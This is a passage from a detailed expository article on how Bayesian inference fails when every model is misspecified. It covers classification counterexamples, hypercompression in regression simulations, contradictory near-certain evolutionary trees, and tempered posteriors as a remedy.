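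Another objection is that the noise model is wrong by design, since a constant error rate ignores the difference between easy and hard examples. Grünwald and Langford answer that people who build classifiers rarely know how the noise depends on the input. When they described the problem to three self-declared Bayesians, all three proposed the same conversion. The failure also occurs when the model is only mildly wrong. In one variant, the constant error rate is the only false assumption, since the good classifier errs only on hard examples and no rule could beat it. The failure can occur even when the KL divergence between the truth and the best available predictor is arbitrarily small.

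Changing the prior is a less promising fix. Grünwald and Langford show that the failure persists even when the prior is "objectively correct", meaning that the good classifier is drawn at random from the prior itself. How fast the prior falls does matter. If naming the k-th classifier takes 2 log₂ k bits instead of log₂ k, the error rate that the construction can produce drops from H(μ)/2 to H(μ)/4. A best error rate of 20% then gives no failure by this argument, though a best rate of 5% can still become 7%. If each classifier had half the weight of the one before, the construction would fail, because naming the lucky classifier would take around 2^(0.7m) bits.

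The restriction that matters most in practice is on the size of the class. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way, and in this construction it is infinite. Grünwald and Langford point out that when it is finite, the posterior does settle on the best classifier. But a large finite class can behave like an infinite one for a long time. Their analysis implies that, for a class of n classifiers, Bayesian inference can do worse than the Occam rule while the number of examples, m, is below log₂ n. A million binary switches specify 2^1,000,000 classifiers, so with a class of that size Bayesian inference could do worse for up to about a million examples.

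### Two attempted repairs

One solution is to let the error rate depend on the input. Bayesian users of decision trees often do this by estimating a separate error rate in each leaf. If the trees can have any depth, the class covers every possible relation between inputs and labels, so it is no longer misspecified. But the class is also much larger, so learning may require much more data.

Another remedy is to add all mixtures of the models to the class, since convexity generally restores convergence. Grünwald and Langford show with three classifiers that selection can then converge to a mixture that classifies worse than any of them alone. For each example, one classifier chosen at random is right, and a single coin toss determines whether the other two are both right or both wrong. Each classifier alone errs a third of the time and has a log loss of 0.92 bits. The best mixture has a log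 loss of only 0.79 bits. It weights the three equally and sets their error rates to zero, but its majority vote is wrong half the time.

In this example, a single classifier with θ = 1/3 is calibrated, since it gives its answer a probability of two thirds and is right two thirds of the time. The mixture is miscalibrated because, in the half of cases where the three classifiers disagree, it gives the majority's answer a probability of two thirds even though that answer is never right. The mixture still has lower log loss than the single classifier because it is certain and correct in the other half.

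### Failures when the class contains the truth

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that Bayesian inference can also fail without misspecification. Their results rely on an uncountable class and a prior that gives extremely little weight to the neighbourhood of the truth. The Grünwald–Langford class can be countable, and the best available predictor can have a prior weight arbitrarily close to 1. If a countable class contained the truth, a theorem of Joseph Doob would guarantee convergence for any positive prior weight on the truth.

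A closer parallel is Andrew Barron's counterexample, which Bariletto and Walker (2025) describe in detail in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*. The data are uniform between 0 and 1, and half of the prior goes to smooth densities that include the uniform one. The other half goes to densities that equal 2 on half of a set of tiny intervals and 0 on the rest. Some of these happen to equal 2 at all n data points, which gives them 2ⁿ times the likelihood of the truth, and again and again the posterior moves almost entirely onto them. Bad classifiers can be selected through chance fits in much the same way. Bariletto and Walker argue that this should not worry practitioners, because the prior has to be built around the unknown truth. Barron's model converges for every other density in its class. Their argument assumes that the truth is close to hypotheses with positive prior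 weight, so it does not cover misspecified classes.

MDL avoids one of the two kinds of failure that can affect Bayesian inference. Grünwald (2007), in a post titled *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it*, argues that MDL rules out the Diaconis–Freedman priors because descriptions based on them fail to compress data from some distributions in the class. MDL therefore converges whenever the truth is in the class, whereas Bayesian inference with an arbitrary prior may not. A commenter replied that a Bayesian could adopt the same restriction on priors. Grünwald concedes that both methods can fail when the truth is outside the class.

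### Later extensions

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, found the exact worst case for the MDL rule. If the best classifier has error rate μ, the selected one can approach an error rate of

1 − 2^(−H(μ))

and in the limit can do no worse. At μ = 0.2 this is 0.394, compared with the 0.361 of the original proof. Their construction drops the easy examples and lets each bad classifier err independently 35% of the time. A perfect record then has probability 0.65ᵐ and costs only 0.62 bits per example to name. The worst case always stays better than guessing, but it can be many times the best error rate. A best rate of 1% can become 5.4%.

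Zhu and Srebro also multiply each classifier's description length by a factor λ. No fixed λ removes the problem, because classifiers that fit the examples moderately well by chance have much shorter descriptions than those that fit perfectly, and the rule still selects some of them. If λ grows with the number of examples m, but more slowly than m/log m, the rule converges. A λ of about √m works best, which roughly matches the Occam rule.

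In *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026) show that the failure also occurs with continuous priors and with the full Bayesian posterior. They measure the average error of a classifier drawn at random from the posterior. Their result does not establish how large the gap can be for the mixture's vote, where independent errors may cancel. They also leave open whether their upper bounds hold for the full posterior.

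Whether the same failure occurs with neural networks is still largely an open question. In 2004 Grünwald and Langford called it a weakness that their classifiers output only 0 or 1, because the conversion they used is mostly applied to real-valued outputs such as those of neural networks. In the 2007 version they wrote that misspecification in such models "strongly suggests (but does not prove)" that similar failures exist. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) gives a toy example in which standard Bayesian logistic regression, which has real-valued outputs, fails under misspecification, but this is not a general theorem.

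The closest theorems about networks concern perfect fits to noisy labels. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, showed that the shortest program with a perfect fit generalises imperfectly but not disastrously. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved a similar result for deep networks with binary weights, both for the smallest network that fits every training label and for one drawn at random from all the networks that do. If a simple network generates the labels and noise independently flips 20% of them, both have an error rate near 32%, where the best possible is 20%.

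These networks fit the noise because the learning rule requires a perfect fit. Harel and colleagues show that memorising the flipped labels takes about H(0.2) = 0.72 binary weights per example, which is about how much memorising them reduces the log loss. So it is unclear whether selection by likelihood would favour the memorising network if it could choose a noise rate instead. The theorems also require at least 16 layers and cover networks with 0-or-1 outputs, not the real-valued networks that gradient descent trains.

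## Regression simulations in which good log loss hides bad predictors

The classification counterexample is a proof, but it concerns a learning problem that is unlikely to arise in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen used standard priors to look for the same failure in linear regression, one of the most widely used statistical methods. They posted a long report of their simulations in 2014 and published a shorter, reworked version in 2017. Simulations use only finite data, so these prove less than the counterexample, but they show more clearly how a posterior made up of poor predictors can have a good log loss.

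### The set-up

Linear regression predicts a number Y from a weighted sum of inputs, where the weights are called coefficients. In the main experiment, the hypothesis class combines 51 models. The first uses no inputs, the second uses one, and so on up to all 50. Every hypothesis gives a bell curve for Y whose centre depends on the inputs but whose variance is constant. The constant variance is the only false assumption in the experiment.

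A fair coin decides the kind of each observation. If it lands heads, all the inputs and Y are exactly zero. Grünwald and van Ommen call these points "easy". If it lands tails, the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and

Y = 0.1 (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise

where the noise has variance 0.05. The other 46 inputs are irrelevant. In a control experiment every observation is of this second, regular kind and the noise variance is 0.025. The average noise is then the same as before, but the constant-variance assumption is true.

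Even in the misspecified case, the class contains the correct coefficients. The best available predictor uses them and states a variance of 0.025, the average of 0 and 0.05. For a single hypothesis with mean squared error R and stated variance σ², the expected log loss in natural logarithms is

R/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

At any fixed variance, a smaller squared error means a smaller log loss, and for any given coefficients the best variance is R. The hypothesis with the lowest expected log loss therefore also has the lowest squared error, and it is reliable. The false assumption about noise thus seems to do little harm if a statistician only wants good coefficients.

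### What standard Bayesian regression did

Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. With the misspecified class, the squared error of standard Bayesian regression was about three times the best available until roughly 100 observations. The posterior also favoured models with many irrelevant inputs until about 150 observations, when it concentrated on the four-input model.

They measured overconfidence with a self-confidence ratio:

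self-confidence ratio = actual expected squared error / squared error implied by the predictive distribution

Both quantities are averages over the inputs. A reliable predictor has a ratio of 1, and a ratio above 1 means the predictions are worse than the predictive distribution implies. Standard Bayesian regression had a ratio above 1 until it recovered.

With 100 inputs available instead of 50, recovery took much longer. In the control experiment, standard Bayesian regression did very well on squared error, model size and reliability, and the extra 50 inputs made almost no difference. So the large model class did harm only when combined with the false assumption about noise.

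The same pattern appeared in Bayesian ridge regression, which always uses all 50 inputs and relies on the prior to shrink their coefficients towards zero. Squared error and reliability were poor at first and improved very slowly.

Standard Bayes recovers in every case Grünwald and van Ommen could run, so the simulations do not establish the stronger form of claim (c), that the failure persists as the data keep growing. Because recovery takes longer with 100 inputs, they infer that it would never happen with infinitely many, but they say this is not a proof.

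### Why the large models win

At the easy points each coefficient is multiplied by zero, so any hypothesis with an intercept near zero fits them almost perfectly. Only the regular points constrain the coefficients. Among 100 observations, about 50 are regular points, and a hypothesis with 50 coefficients can pass close to nearly all of them. The remaining errors are small, so the posterior favours a small variance. This also raises the likelihood at every easy point, although the extra inputs do nothing to explain those points.

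A rough calculation with the experiment's priors puts the 50-input model about 20 bits ahead of the four-input model at 100 observations in the misspecified case. It gains about 130 bits from its closer fit and loses about 110 because it spreads its prior over many more coefficients and has a lower prior weight. In the control experiment, all 100 points constrain the coefficients, so the closer fit gains only about 45 bits while the loss is about 150, which leaves the four-input model well ahead. With 150 observations in the misspecified case, the gain is about 100 bits and the loss about 135, so the four-input model is ahead again. This agrees with the recovery in the simulations and suggests that offering more inputs delays recovery because the number of regular points has to outgrow the number of coefficients.

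### Bad members, good mixture

The posterior is now spread over many hypotheses with different, mostly wrong coefficients and a variance that is far too small. At the easy points, they all correctly predict that Y is very close to zero. At the regular points, their predictions differ, and averaging many narrow bell curves with different centres gives a wide curve. The predictive mixture therefore has a small variance at the easy points and a large one at the regular points. This pattern roughly matches the real noise, and no single hypothesis in the class can produce it.

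An example with round numbers shows the effect on each measure. Suppose each hypothesis in the posterior predicts a variance of 0.0025, a tenth of the best value. Suppose also that the hypotheses differ enough at regular points to give the mixture a variance of 0.075 there. The mixture's central prediction has a mean squared error of 0.15 at these points, of which 0.05 is unavoidable noise.

| Predictor | Stated variance at zero | Stated variance elsewhere | Mean squared error | Self-confidence ratio | Log loss relative to the best single hypothesis (bits per point) |
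|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single hypothesis | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 | 0 |
| Typical hypothesis in the posterior | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.11 | 45 | 30 worse |
| Predictive mixture | 0.0025 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1.9 | 0.43 better |

Compared with the best single hypothesis, the mixture gains 1.66 bits at each easy point and loses 0.79 bits at each regular point. The two kinds of point are equally common, so the mixture has the better log loss overall, even though its squared error is three times as large and almost twice what its own predictions imply. The formula that ties log loss to squared error does not prevent this, because it holds only for single bell curves with constant variance.

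The simulations show the same trade-off. In a variant where the inputs are polynomials of a single number, Grünwald and van Ommen plotted the mixture's variance after 50 observations. Where that number was zero, the variance was far below the best constant value, but the mixture's central prediction was wrong almost everywhere else.

### Hypercompression

Grünwald and van Ommen use the term "hypercompression" for this lead in total log loss over the best available predictor. The name comes from coding, since the mixture gives a shorter code for the data than the best member of the class does.

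In the plotted run, the mixture stayed ahead until about 100 observations. At around 90, its lead was more than 30 units of natural log loss, or 43 bits. By the same use of Markov's inequality as before, if a hypothesis drawn from the prior had generated the data, the chance that the mixture beats it by K units would be at most e^(−K). For K = 30, that is less than one in ten trillion.

Barron's bound explains why hypercompression accompanies this kind of failure. If the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the best available predictor, the posterior can remain concentrated elsewhere only while the mixture of other hypotheses does about as well or better.

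A forecaster with real data does not know the best available predictor, so cannot observe the mixture's lead over it. But they can compare the mixture's log loss with the average log loss of hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior. The two are close when the hypotheses with most of the posterior weight make similar predictions. In the simulation, the random draws had a very high log loss until about 100 observations, after which it was nearly as low as the mixture's. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that, under simplifying conditions, a Bayesian who trusts the class should expect this difference to shrink roughly like (log n)/n. A difference that stays large is then evidence against the class. The theorem requires bounded likelihood ratios, which this regression class does not have, so here it only suggests a check.

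Hypercompression is harmless when only log loss matters, as in data compression, and Grünwald and van Ommen say standard Bayesian prediction is fine for that purpose. But hypercompression is a problem for people who want accurate central predictions or a reliable estimate of their own error, and who take a good log loss as a sign that they have both.

A weaker effect can occur even when the class contains the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen call it spurious compression in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*. The mixture then converges to the truth and predicts well, but the individual hypotheses with most of the posterior weight do not, so credible intervals can be meaningless.

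### Benign and bad misspecification

Whether hypercompression can last depends on the shape of the class. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some mixture of hypotheses has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than the best single hypothesis, and "benign" if no mixture does. In a class closed under mixing, every mixture is itself a hypothesis, so misspecification is always benign. The mixture may still beat the best single hypothesis by chance on a short run of data, but not systematically.

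Linear regression is not closed under mixing, even though the average of two straight lines is another straight line, because a mixture averages probabilities rather than lines. If one hypothesis has a narrow bell curve around 1 and another has one around −1, their mixture has two humps, while the hypothesis for the average line has a single hump at 0. Closing the class would require allowing every mixture of bell curves, with any number of components, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. The best member of the enlarged class also need not have the smallest squared error, since the formula that guaranteed this covers only the original hypotheses.

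Fixing the variance in advance tests this explanation. A mixture of bell curves is never narrower than its narrowest component, so if every hypothesis must state a variance well above 0.025, the mixture cannot become narrow enough to gain from the easy points, and hypercompression should disappear. In the experiments that average over models of different sizes, standard Bayes did work well with a large fixed variance.

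Ridge regression fits the explanation less well. With the prior used there, the central prediction does not depend on the fixed variance in the hypotheses, so the squared error must be just as bad with a variance too large for hypercompression as with a small one. A simpler cause probably contributes, which is that the prior constrains 46 irrelevant coefficients too weakly. In the control experiment for ridge regression, Grünwald and van Ommen were surprised to find that standard Bayes did worse than a tempered version even though the model class was correct. They traced this to a prior under which the expected size of the coefficients was much larger than their true size.

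### Other methods on the same data

Grünwald and van Ommen also found problems with several familiar alternatives to Bayesian model selection. They tried AIC and BIC, which add a penalty for each parameter to a fitted model's log loss, and three forms of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to.

AIC and generalised cross-validation had similar squared errors and model sizes to standard Bayes, but recovered less well as data accumulated. Leave-one-out cross-validation kept choosing overly large models in a substantial share of runs. BIC and ten-fold cross-validation eventually found the four-input model. Squared error initially rose with more data under all five methods, so the fault does not lie only in Bayes' rule.

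Cross-validation can also set the strength of the prior relative to the data. When Grünwald and van Ommen used it to choose the likelihood exponent, scoring the mixture by log loss "behaved terribly", since log loss rewards hypercompression. Scoring by squared error gave small squared errors. Choosing the strength of the ridge prior by likelihood, known as empirical Bayes, also failed, although it was the best method when the model class was correct. These results suggest that likelihood is a poor criterion for choosing how much weight to give the likelihood. Tempering with an exponent chosen by a different criterion did much better on these data.

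### How contrived the data are

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that the experiment is "evilly chosen" and that someone who looked at the data would presumably notice the problem, since half of the observations are identical. They varied the data and the priors to find out how much the results depend on this design.

Neither changing the distribution of the inputs nor moving the easy points away from zero while keeping them on the true regression line made much difference. The effect shrank when only a quarter of the points were easy. It also shrank, but did not vanish, when the easy points had some spread, with inputs and noise a fifth as large as at the regular points. This variant is closer to real data, where some measurements are less noisy than others. Making the true coefficients ten times as large also helped, since the posterior then found the right model soon after 50 observations.

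The choice of prior mattered more. With a prior that follows published recommendations for regression, standard Bayes worked well when half the points were easy. At 75% easy points the failure returned, with squared errors about 20 times as large as before. The g-prior, another popular choice, did badly at every setting tested. So a better prior can protect against a given degree of misspecification, but the statistician would need to know that degree in advance.

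All the variants keep noise that differs between inputs, and none contains the outliers that textbooks warn about. The damage comes from points that lie too close to the regression line. Grünwald and van Ommen also defend the use of a wrong model class. Statisticians often use a class they know is wrong in some respect because it contains a good enough predictor for the task. In this experiment the class contains the best possible predictor, but standard Bayes needs far more data than it should to find it. This is a good reply to the advice to build a better model, though it leaves open how often real data have this structure.

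### Later simulations and real data

In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, De Heide and colleagues extended the simulations using the Bayesian lasso, whose prior favours coefficients close to zero. The lasso had succeeded on the original data, but this time they replaced the separate inputs with sine and cosine waves of a single number x. The true curve was flat at zero, and about half of the observations again lay exactly at (0, 0).

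With 50 observations, standard Bayes fitted a wavy curve to the noise, although the prior favoured the flat one. The variance of its predictive mixture was small near the data points and large between them, as expected from the hypercompression account. A prior that favours simple curves therefore does not always prevent such overfitting. The paper confirms the effect with a different prior and different inputs, but it is not an independent replication because Grünwald is one of its four authors.

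Results on real data are mixed. Grünwald and van Ommen cite de Heide's preliminary study of daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London, two data sets in which the noise appears to vary with the input. Standard Bayes overfitted both, and a tempered posterior predicted substantially better. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* also reports two real data sets on which the standard Bayesian lasso and a related method, the horseshoe, did much worse than tempered versions.

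An earlier test had the opposite result. Grünwald and van Ommen report that Jansen, in a 2013 master's thesis, compared the standard Bayesian lasso with a partly tempered version on several real data sets, and the standard version did somewhat better on most of them. They object that Jansen's hybrid method also does poorly on their own simulated data, so the comparison is weak evidence about tempering done properly. That is a reasonable defence of tempering, but the thesis also contains no evidence that standard Bayes failed badly on those data sets. The data sets on which it did fail are few and have the uneven noise that the simulations were built around.

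## Wrong models compared on real data: evolutionary trees

Biologists have used Bayesian methods on thousands of data sets to work out how species are related, and the answers often have probabilities close to 1. Each model combines a tree, which shows the order in which species split from common ancestors, with a substitution model, which gives the rates at which DNA letters change along the branches. Biologists usually fix the substitution model and compare trees by the probability each gives to the DNA of living species, averaged over possible branch lengths.

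The first such calculation, which Ziheng Yang helped make in 1996, used 739 DNA sites and gave one tree of five great ape species a probability of 0.9999. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call that figure uncomfortably high, although the tree itself was reasonable. Biologists now commonly print the probability of a group of species only when it is below 100%, because most are 100%. But near-certain answers can conflict when biologists change the substitution model, sample different species, or analyse proteins instead of the DNA that encodes them.

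### Near-certain trees that contradict each other

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, measured such conflicts on mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus. Fourteen species allow about 316 billion unrooted trees (trees that don't specify the position of the common ancestor). Under the most flexible DNA model, two of these trees held 99% of the posterior probability.

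Huggins and Miller found the 99% set of trees under five substitution models and compared the sets in pairs. In five of the ten pairs the two sets had no tree in common, and in a sixth the overlap was 0.2%. Four of those six pairs involved the simplest model, so its crude assumptions explain part of the conflict. But two of the richer DNA models, which agreed almost completely, had no tree in common with the set from a model of the amino acids that the same DNA encodes.

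They also split each species' sequence in half and analysed each half separately with the same model. Under the simplest DNA model and the amino-acid model, the 99% sets from the two halves had no tree in common. Under two richer DNA models, the overlap was 9% and 38%.

Whatever the true whale tree is, at least one of the 99% claims is false, because two sets with no tree in common cannot both contain it. Different genes can have different histories, but that is unlikely to explain the conflict here, since animals normally inherit mitochondrial DNA as a single unit. The comparison doesn't show which claim is false or how often such claims fail across the field.

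Measuring that requires data whose true tree is known, which usually means simulated data. *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data* (2025) compares five ways of estimating support for groups of species on such data. All five overstated it, and the widely used Bayesian program MrBayes was the second most overconfident. For large trees, building a 95% credible set is difficult because nearly every tree the program samples may be unique. Klawitter and Drummond (2026), in *Bayesian credible sets for phylogenetic tree topologies with applications to coverage analysis*, offer a way to build these sets, so that researchers can use simulations to check how often they contain the true tree.

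### Three ways to be equally wrong

Yang and Zhu found that when two models have the same KL divergence from the truth, how the posterior behaves as data accumulate depends on whether their best-fitting versions make the same predictions.

In the "good" case, the models overlap and share their best version. Suppose a coin is fair, one model allows any heads probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and the other allows any from 0 to 1. The posterior probability of the narrower model settles at 5/6 because its prior is five times as dense around the truth. Scientists rarely compare models like these, since such models do not express opposing hypotheses.

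In the "bad" case the models do not overlap, but their best versions approach the same predictions. In Yang and Zhu's example, a balance has no bias, but under one model it reads too low by some unknown amount and under the other it reads too high. The estimated bias ends up almost zero under both. The posterior probability of either model then varies from one data set to the next, however large the data sets are. If the models use the correct measurement variance, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so one model or the other gets more than 99% in 2% of data sets. If they use a ninth of the true variance, that figure is 44% by Yang and Zhu's formula.

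The "ugly" case arises when the best versions still make different predictions. The posterior then goes to 0 or 1 at random, as with the two equally wrong coins described earlier.

For near-ties, Huggins and Miller's theorem implies an approximate formula for the chance that the worse of two models is ahead:

chance ≈ Φ(−√n × d/s)

Here d is the better model's average lead in log-likelihood per observation, s is the standard deviation of that lead, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In a large data set, the model with the higher likelihood usually has almost all of the posterior probability. Yang and Zhu compare two hypotheses about a fair coin, that the probability of heads is 0.42 and that it is 0.6, of which 0.42 is slightly better. The formula gives the worse hypothesis a 26% chance of leading after 1,000 tosses, and that chance falls below 1% only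 after about 13,000. Yang and Zhu report that the worse hypothesis had a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of data sets of 1,000 tosses.

### Simulated trees

Comparisons of evolutionary trees can fall into any of these cases. In the "star-tree paradox", a simulation generates DNA from a tree on which all the species split at the same moment. The analysis considers only the three trees on which one pair of species split later than the rest. All three are equally far from the true tree, so biologists expected each to get a probability of about one third. Instead, the probabilities varied from one data set to another, and sometimes one tree got strong support.

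Earlier studies of the paradox used the correct substitution model, which gives the "bad" behaviour. Yang and Zhu made the model wrong in one respect, by simulating sites that evolved at different rates but assuming a single rate in the analysis. They used four species and did not assume that all lineages evolve at the same speed. Each of the three possible trees fitted best with an inner branch of length 0.010, although the true length was zero. Presumably the fast sites produce more chance resemblances between species than the single-rate model predicts, and a short shared branch accounts for some of them. The three trees are therefore wrong in different ways, which is the "ugly" case. The share of data sets in which one tree had a posterior probability above 99% rose from 8% for the shortest sequences to 97% for the longest.

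Yang and Zhu consider this the most realistic of their star-tree simulations, since real substitution models are always wrong to some degree. In a further simulation one of the three trees was true, but with a very short inner branch (0.002). They ran 1,000 data sets at each length:

| DNA sites | True tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of data sets | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
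| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Adding data made the results worse before it made them better. The whale sequences have 10,605 sites, close to the number in the worst row, though the range of site counts that causes trouble depends on the branch lengths and on how wrong the substitution model is. The true tree wins with enough data, so this is the finite-data form of claim (c), not the persistent one. The wrong tree also predicts new DNA sites almost as well as the true one, or the data would have separated them sooner. Choosing it can therefore mislead a biologist about the past while barely increasing log loss.

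Dependence between neighbouring DNA sites may also explain some or all of the extreme probabilities on real data. If the sites do not evolve independently, the analysis counts the same evidence more than once. Yang and Zhu reply that this problem should be worst in protein-coding genes, whereas non-coding DNA gives the more extreme results. Their reply is not decisive, because non-coding DNA also changes faster and so carries more information.

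### Economics and brain imaging

The same problem occurs in economics. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined an influential comparison of nine versions of a model of the US economy, in which one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35% of the resamples, one version's probability exceeded 0.99, and five different versions did so at least once. The economists who published the original comparison had continued to use their base version despite its probability of 0.01.

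A study of how the brain processes speech had a similar weakness. The original analysis conclusively supported one region as the point where sound entered the modelled network, but a noticeable share of the resamples conclusively supported another.

Odds can vary between samples even when one of the models is true. By the Markov bound described earlier, though, there would then be at most about a 1% chance of a given rival leading the true model by 99 to 1. Conclusive support for five different versions is hard to reconcile with that limit. Resampling only approximates drawing new data, because it repeats some observations and omits others. The whale comparison is stronger in this respect because its two halves are separate real data.

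Oelrich and colleagues also derived what makes the log odds unstable, for two linear regressions that state the same noise variance:

variance of log odds = rD + r²F/2

D measures how far apart the two models' best predictions are, relative to the stated variance. F counts the flexibility that the models do not share. The ratio r is the true noise variance divided by the stated one. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, r is 4 and the two terms grow by factors of 4 and 16. The formula does not directly include how wrong the models are, but badly wrong models can differ more from each other. Comparing a few widely separated models is therefore riskier than comparing many that each differ only slightly from the next.

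### Do posterior probabilities only rank the models offered?

Defenders of standard practice can argue that a posterior probability only compares the models being considered. On this view, 99.99% for a tree means that the data support it more than the other trees under the assumed substitution model, and anyone who reads more into it has misused the method. Yang and Zhu accept that this argument may be legitimate. In *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) make the related point that a model can get a high probability just because the alternatives are worse.

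The reply explains how a confidently chosen model can describe the world badly, but not how a confident ranking can itself be wrong. In the simulation with the short branch, the true tree was the best candidate, yet with 10,000 sites the analysis still gave a wrong tree more than 99% probability in a sixth of data sets. The two halves of the whale DNA gave incompatible rankings of the same trees under the same model.

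It is also unclear what the user should have added to the list of trees. In principle the list was already complete, but the model of how DNA changes was wrong. Three decades of work have produced much richer substitution models without removing the problem. Some biologists have suggested adding the star tree as a hypothesis. Yang and Zhu grant that this resolves the original paradox, but they object that a simultaneous split may be biologically implausible and that the results become extremely sensitive to the prior. Adding the star tree should also fail in their four-species simulation with the wrong substitution model. The best-fitting inner branch there is longer than zero, so enough data would count against the star tree even though it is true.

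### Treating log-likelihoods as data

Choi and colleagues propose directly estimating how well each model fits and how uncertain that estimate is. They compute each model's log loss on each observation, which gives a table with one row per observation and one column per model. The average of a column estimates that model's expected log loss, and so its KL divergence up to a constant shared by all the models. They then fit a multivariate normal distribution to the rows, so that the uncertainty estimates account for correlations between the models' losses. The method does not require any of the candidate models to be true.

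Yang and Zhu's coin example shows the difference. Suppose a fair coin gives 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, an unremarkable result. Bayes' rule adds up the log-likelihoods and favours a heads probability of 0.6 over 0.42 by about 1,200 to 1. The average lead of 0.6 is 0.0071 natural-log units per toss, with a standard error of 0.0115. Treating the log-likelihoods as data therefore gives a probability of about 73% that 0.6 is closer to the truth. This still favours the wrong hypothesis, since 0.42 is closer to 0.5, but no longer with near-certainty.

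This caution makes the new method slower when one of the hypotheses is true. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, Bayes' rule would typically reach 99.9% after about 106 tosses, while the new method would need about 285.

Choi and colleagues add a tolerance to model selection. Their score favours the simplest model whose expected log loss is within the tolerance of the best, and the best-fitting one if several are equally simple. Their main theorem is that, as data accumulate, the score tends to 1 for every model that meets these criteria and to 0 for the rest. The scores of two tied models therefore both approach 1, whereas the standard posterior would concentrate on one of them at random.

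They tried the method on the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, asking how many bell curves are needed to describe the distribution. The standard posterior shifted toward more curves as the sample grew, and with 4,000 galaxies it ranged from 10 to 25. Under the new method, eight or fewer were enough for anyone willing to give up 1% of the achievable improvement over a flat distribution. In simulations with seven candidate models, the method had the lowest average error at every sample size and tolerance. The comparison favoured the method, because the tolerance defined the right answer and standard Bayesian selection does not use one. At the strictest tolerance, where the right answer was the simplest model containing the true distribution, standard selection was competitive.

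Choi and colleagues do not apply their method to evolutionary trees, which would be a hard test. The method has to evaluate every candidate, which is impossible with 316 billion trees. The calculation would be easy for four species, which have only three possible unrooted trees. But they warn that the method can itself be overconfident when observations are not independent, and neighbouring DNA sites may not be.

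## Tempering the likelihood or replacing it

If every hypothesis is wrong, a forecaster has some reason to give the likelihood less weight than Bayes' rule does. The simplest way is to raise the likelihood to a power η before applying the rule:

tempered posterior weight ∝ prior weight × (likelihood)^η

Tempering raises the likelihood to the power η, which multiplies every log-likelihood by η. Setting η to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With η = 0.1, a thousand observations shift the odds about as much as a hundred normally would.

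### The two coins, tempered

The forecaster in the earlier example considers only coins with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 cuts the 0.8 coin's lead from 20 bits to 2, or odds of 4 to 1, which is a more sensible reaction to a slight surplus of heads. But if the true coin is fair, the lead of one coin over the other typically grows like the square root of the number of tosses, so tempering only delays a 20-bit lead until there have been about a hundred times as many tosses.

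If the true probability is 0.6, the evidence for 0.8 builds up at 0.04 bits a toss instead of 0.4. The forecaster still ends up predicting 0.8, but takes ten times as many tosses to get there. In a class this small, a fixed exponent delays false certainty and miscalibration but doesn't prevent them.

Tempering also makes the forecaster somewhat less coherent. Before any toss, each coin has half the weight, so averaging over the coins gives two heads in a row a probability of (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. An ordinary Bayesian who works toss by toss gets the same answer, 0.5 × 0.68. With η = 0.1, the first head barely changes the weights, and the toss-by-toss answer is 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that tempered posteriors generally have this mismatch. The successive forecasts still define a probability distribution over sequences, but it is no longer the prior-weighted average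 of the hypotheses.

### Why tempering can do more in a rich class

In a finite class the ordinary posterior finds the best available predictor p* anyway. In an infinite class it may never do so, because at every sample size some new bad hypothesis fits the data by luck. Tempering can prevent this. Suppose the class is countable and p* has prior weight w*. The tempered odds of a whole set of rivals against p* are

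Σⱼ (wⱼ/w*) × (likelihood of j / likelihood of p*)^η

Suppose that for each of these rivals, the expected value of [pⱼ(z)/p*(z)]^η on a single observation is at most c, where c < 1 is the same for all of them. With n independent observations, the expected value of the sum is then at most cⁿ/w*, which goes to zero as n grows, however many rivals there are.

When the true distribution is not among the candidates, rare runs of data that happen to favour a worse predictor can push the expected likelihood ratio above 1. Raising the likelihood to a small power reduces the effect of these runs. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same kind of exponent in their proof, but here it is part of the updating rule.

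Tempering changes the outcome in the classification counterexample, where the good classifier errs 20% of the time and the bad ones 35%. Suppose their errors are independent and the assumed error rates come from a countable list that includes 20%. At η = 1, a bad classifier with an assumed error rate near zero has an expected likelihood ratio of 1.3 against the good one. At η = ½, the expected tempered ratio is at most 0.99 for any assumed error rate, so the tempered posterior settles on the good classifier. In code lengths, a perfect fit saves 0.72 bits per example at η = 1, slightly more than the 0.70 bits needed to name the lucky classifier. At η = ½ it saves only 0.36 bits.

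The bound at η = ½ stops working once the bad classifiers err less than a third of the time. This agrees with Zhu and Srebro's theorem that no fixed multiple of the description length is safe for every learning problem. Multiplying the description length by λ is the same as tempering with η = 1/λ, so the right exponent also depends on the problem.

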